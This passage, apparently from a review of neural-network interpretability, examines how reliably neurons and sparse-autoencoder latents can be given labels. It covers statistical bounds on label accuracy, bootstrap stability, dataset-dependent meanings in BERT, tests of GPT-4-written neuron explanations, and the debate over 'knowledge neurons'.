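With 10,000 images, 95% confidence and the 1,198 concepts of the standard Broden collection, the margin for accuracy is 2.3 percentage points. This is the tightest guarantee of any of the measures, but accuracy is also the least informative measure for a rarely active neuron. The other measures use only some of the images. Recall uses only those that show the concept, about ten for the rare concept, so its margin is 73 points.

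The theorem assumes that the list of labels is finite and that the inputs are independent samples. The first assumption is mild, because extending the list to every possible ten-word label from a 50,000-word vocabulary would widen the margin for accuracy only to 7.5 points, provided each label had a fixed meaning. The second is harder to meet, because a collection of pictures assembled to illustrate many objects is not a random sample of the inputs a classifier receives in use.

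The guarantee also covers only the concepts on the list. If the right concept isn't listed, the method returns a wrong one, and the theorem shows only that no other listed concept is much better.

Yan and colleagues present the bound as a guarantee of faithfulness, meaning that the label captures the neuron's function. But they measure how well the label matches the activations, not what the neuron does to the output. For example, the label "positive review" matches neuron a4 in the four-neuron network perfectly, even though a4 is idle.

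Their example of a dangerous label is "cloudy lungs" for a neuron in a chest X-ray model that actually responds to one hospital's markings. If cloudy lungs and the markings always occur together in the data, both labels have the same similarity to the neuron, however many X-rays the researcher collects. The researcher can tell which label is right only by using X-rays that show one without the other.

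### How stable labels are

Yan and colleagues also measured how much labels depend on the sample of probing data. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the dataset and relabelled each neuron on every one. With CLIP-Dissect, this took only about 30% longer than a single run, because the activations can be reused.

| Image model | Method | Runs that gave the most frequent label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
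|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was the more stable method on two models but by far the less stable on the third, so a stability figure from one model doesn't apply to another. Some of the instability is harmless. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000, CLIP-Dissect's label for one neuron changed between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", which could all describe the same pictures.

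One proposal is to report a set of labels instead of a single label. Labels are added to the set from most to least frequent until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A theorem bounds the probability that the set contains the correct label, assuming that the correct label is on the list of candidate labels and that its true similarity exceeds every other label's by some amount Δ.

That second assumption is demanding. With accuracy as the measure, 10,000 images and 1,198 concepts, the theory gives 95% confidence of finding the correct label in a single run only if Δ is at least 4.6 percentage points. For a neuron active on 5% of images, a perfect label is only 5 points more accurate than a label that never applies, and the gap between near-synonyms would be much smaller.

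The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images. If those images favour a wrong label, most of the runs will return it. The formula seems to contain a mistake, since it differs between the main text and the appendix, and both versions give a bound of zero when all 100 runs return the same label. The bootstrap frequencies are still a useful measure of sampling noise, but they aren't the probability that a label is right.

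### Meanings that change with the text

Resampling one dataset can't reveal that a label would be different on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a striking example. They ran sentences from several sources through BERT and read the ten that most activated each neuron. (Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a sentence in the last layer.)

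Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have found a convincing label, but the label would have been different for each source.

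Across 25 randomly chosen neurons and four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences, those that activated the neuron most, for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. But they also both saw one for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 coordinates. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the network uses that particular neuron as a unit.

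Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. A different dataset lies in a different region, with other topics.

The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. For 5.9% of the pairs of neurons and words, the trend went in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Based on the figures for each dataset, about 3% would be expected if the two were unrelated. Some neurons therefore kept their meaning across the datasets, but most of the trends in one dataset did not appear in the other.

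Yan and colleagues' bound could hold separately for Quora questions and for novels even if a neuron's best label differed between them. Using varied text helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from many kinds of text, but acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activations on only one kind.

### Testing labels by prediction and by intervention

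Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels GPT-4 gave to neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (the top 0.6%) whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing examples of what the neuron's label described, and they searched a large body of text for other passages that activated it.

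The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the examples that activated them fitted the labels. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly assigned labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had based its labels on the strongest activations.

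GPT-4's score for a label used only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random, so a wrong label could still score well. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of finding one among five is about 0.5%. Among the 300 labels, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so it didn't help identify the better labels.

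Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons influence what their labels describe. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They made such swaps in groups of neurons with related labels, covering numbers, verbs, times and places.

In most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring labels had no more effect than random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. So the activations contained useful information that was missing from the GPT-4 labels. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the behaviour, which suggests that even accurate labels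 for single neurons would have been of limited use for controlling behaviour.

Vague wording also makes a label's error rate hard to measure. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to". With a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items", someone has to decide whether foods such as pasta count before calculating the error rate.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

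Some researchers attach whole facts to neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that BERT uses to complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is". They examined the 3,072 hidden neurons in each of 12 feed-forward blocks and scored each neuron by

score = a · ∫ P′(t·a) dt, for t from 0 to 1

where a is the neuron's activation and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with it. This is the integrated-gradients method. As written here, with only one neuron changing, the integral equals the probability with the neuron intact minus the probability with the neuron at zero. The score is therefore the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, which Dai and colleagues approximated in 20 steps.

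"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons whose attribution score was at least 20% of the maximum and that recurred across a required share of wordings of the same fact. It adjusted that share until each fact had between two and five neurons on average, so the final average of 4.13 is partly a result of this adjustment. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

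The fall under zeroing is expected, because the score already measures the effect of zeroing. A better test measured the neurons' activation on new text from the web. The average was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first.

The four-neuron network shows how this score can mislead. With the smooth output used earlier for gradients, the constant neuron a3 scores 0.999 on a positive review, the duplicates a1 and a2 score 0.047 each, and a4 scores zero. Only a3 passes the 20% cutoff, so the method would identify a constant neuron as storing the information that the review is positive.

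In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't a plural word, though it tends to occur with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

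They also point out that the edits were weak. Zeroing the grammar neurons changed which word BERT preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. In earlier tests by other researchers, attempts to change a fact by using knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The "scattered" result is good evidence against the label "grammatical plural". The small effect of the edits is less decisive, because other neurons may perform the same function. Zeroing a1 alone doesn't change the small network's answer either. Whether a pattern of word use counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

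Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, responded by modifying the theory so that neurons correspond to a particular wording of a question rather than to the fact. They located neurons for several wordings of each fact and calculated the share of neurons that appeared for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below the paper's consistency threshold with all three search methods. Even among the facts above it, the average share was less than 20%.

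Editing gave similar results. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing the neurons found for one wording had a success score of only 0.04 on the other wordings. Erasing the neurons found for all the wordings raised this to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity. The modified theory fits the data better than the original, but it no longer includes the most attractive part of the label, that a few neurons correspond to a fact.

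*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge neurons don't store facts at all. It repeats Dai and colleagues' search on 20 prompts in the last layer of a language model. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt came from the same group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points. The paper concludes that these neurons direct information that arrives through attention, much as a3 lets the small network act on information from a1 and a2.

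The same neurons recurred across unrelated facts, which is strong evidence against labelling each one with a single fact, though it comes from only 20 prompts. The rise in probability is harder to interpret. If the replication used the published formula, zeroing any one of the top neurons should lower the probability, so zeroing them together could raise it only if they interact strongly. A difference in the replication, such as ranking neurons by the absolute size of their scores, could also explain the rise.

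*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) supports a narrower kind of label, which ties a neuron to a person or thing instead of a fact. It finds these neurons by ranking them on how consistently they activate across different prompts about the same entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one such neuron removed the model's recall of facts about that entity but not about others. For most entities, activating the neuron was enough to recover the facts even when the prompt didn't mention the entity. Because the suppression test also checks other entities, it gives much better evidence for a label than a fall in one answer's probability. However, the effects varied between model families and were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B.

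### Neurons compared with sparse-autoencoder latents

Newer evaluations score several properties of a label separately. *FADE* (2025) introduced four measures that later papers have adopted.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written to fit the label activates the unit |
| Responsiveness | Whether existing text that fits the label activates it |
| Purity | Whether the unit stays inactive on other text |
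| Faithfulness | Whether amplifying the unit makes the model write text that fits the label |

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes measuring faithfulness by amplifying and ablating the unit and having a second model judge how often the generated text fits the label in each case. *FADE* reports that labels based on the words a unit promotes did worse on clarity, responsiveness and purity than labels based on the text that activates it, but notably better on faithfulness. A unit may therefore need one label for what activates it and another for what it does.

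In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder latents in two Gemma-2 models. The interpretability score is again a correlation between actual activations and those predicted by GPT-4o-mini. The figures are approximate, and those for neurons are derived from the reported ratios.

| Measure | Neurons | Latents of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
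| Average interpretability score | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Fall in the right answer's probability, all selected units ablated | 45% | 85% |
| Fall in the right answer's probability, one unit ablated | 20% | 60% |

The hidden state contains the output of all earlier layers, which gives its latents an advantage in the ablation test. This advantage doesn't explain the difference in interpretability, because latents of the feed-forward neurons also scored about 0.6. The ablation figures may also be too high because the researchers ablated each latent by rebuilding the activations from the remaining latents, and any error in the rebuilding could itself lower the answer's probability.

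*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of work from 2024, reaches a similar conclusion about Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote labels for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used the labels to predict their activations. The predictions were significantly better for the latents than for the neurons.

Labels for autoencoder units can be unreliable even if they are better than labels for neurons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tried to describe randomly chosen autoencoder units with explicit rules. It found a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% passed a test on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found incorrect automatic labels even among the latents that were most useful for classifying text. So the 129 latents that Enkhbayar selected with knockoffs could all be relevant to sentiment and still have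 misleading descriptions.

It is also not settled that researchers should abandon neurons for autoencoder latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. This result doesn't test whether labels are accurate, but it weakens one reason for preferring latents, which is that they give sparser circuits. Latents also have the drawback that they change when someone retrains the autoencoder.

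For either kind of unit, a label that describes its activations well may still be a poor guide to where to intervene. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons in five language models by how much information about computer networks their activations contained, and separately by the effect of ablating them. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models.
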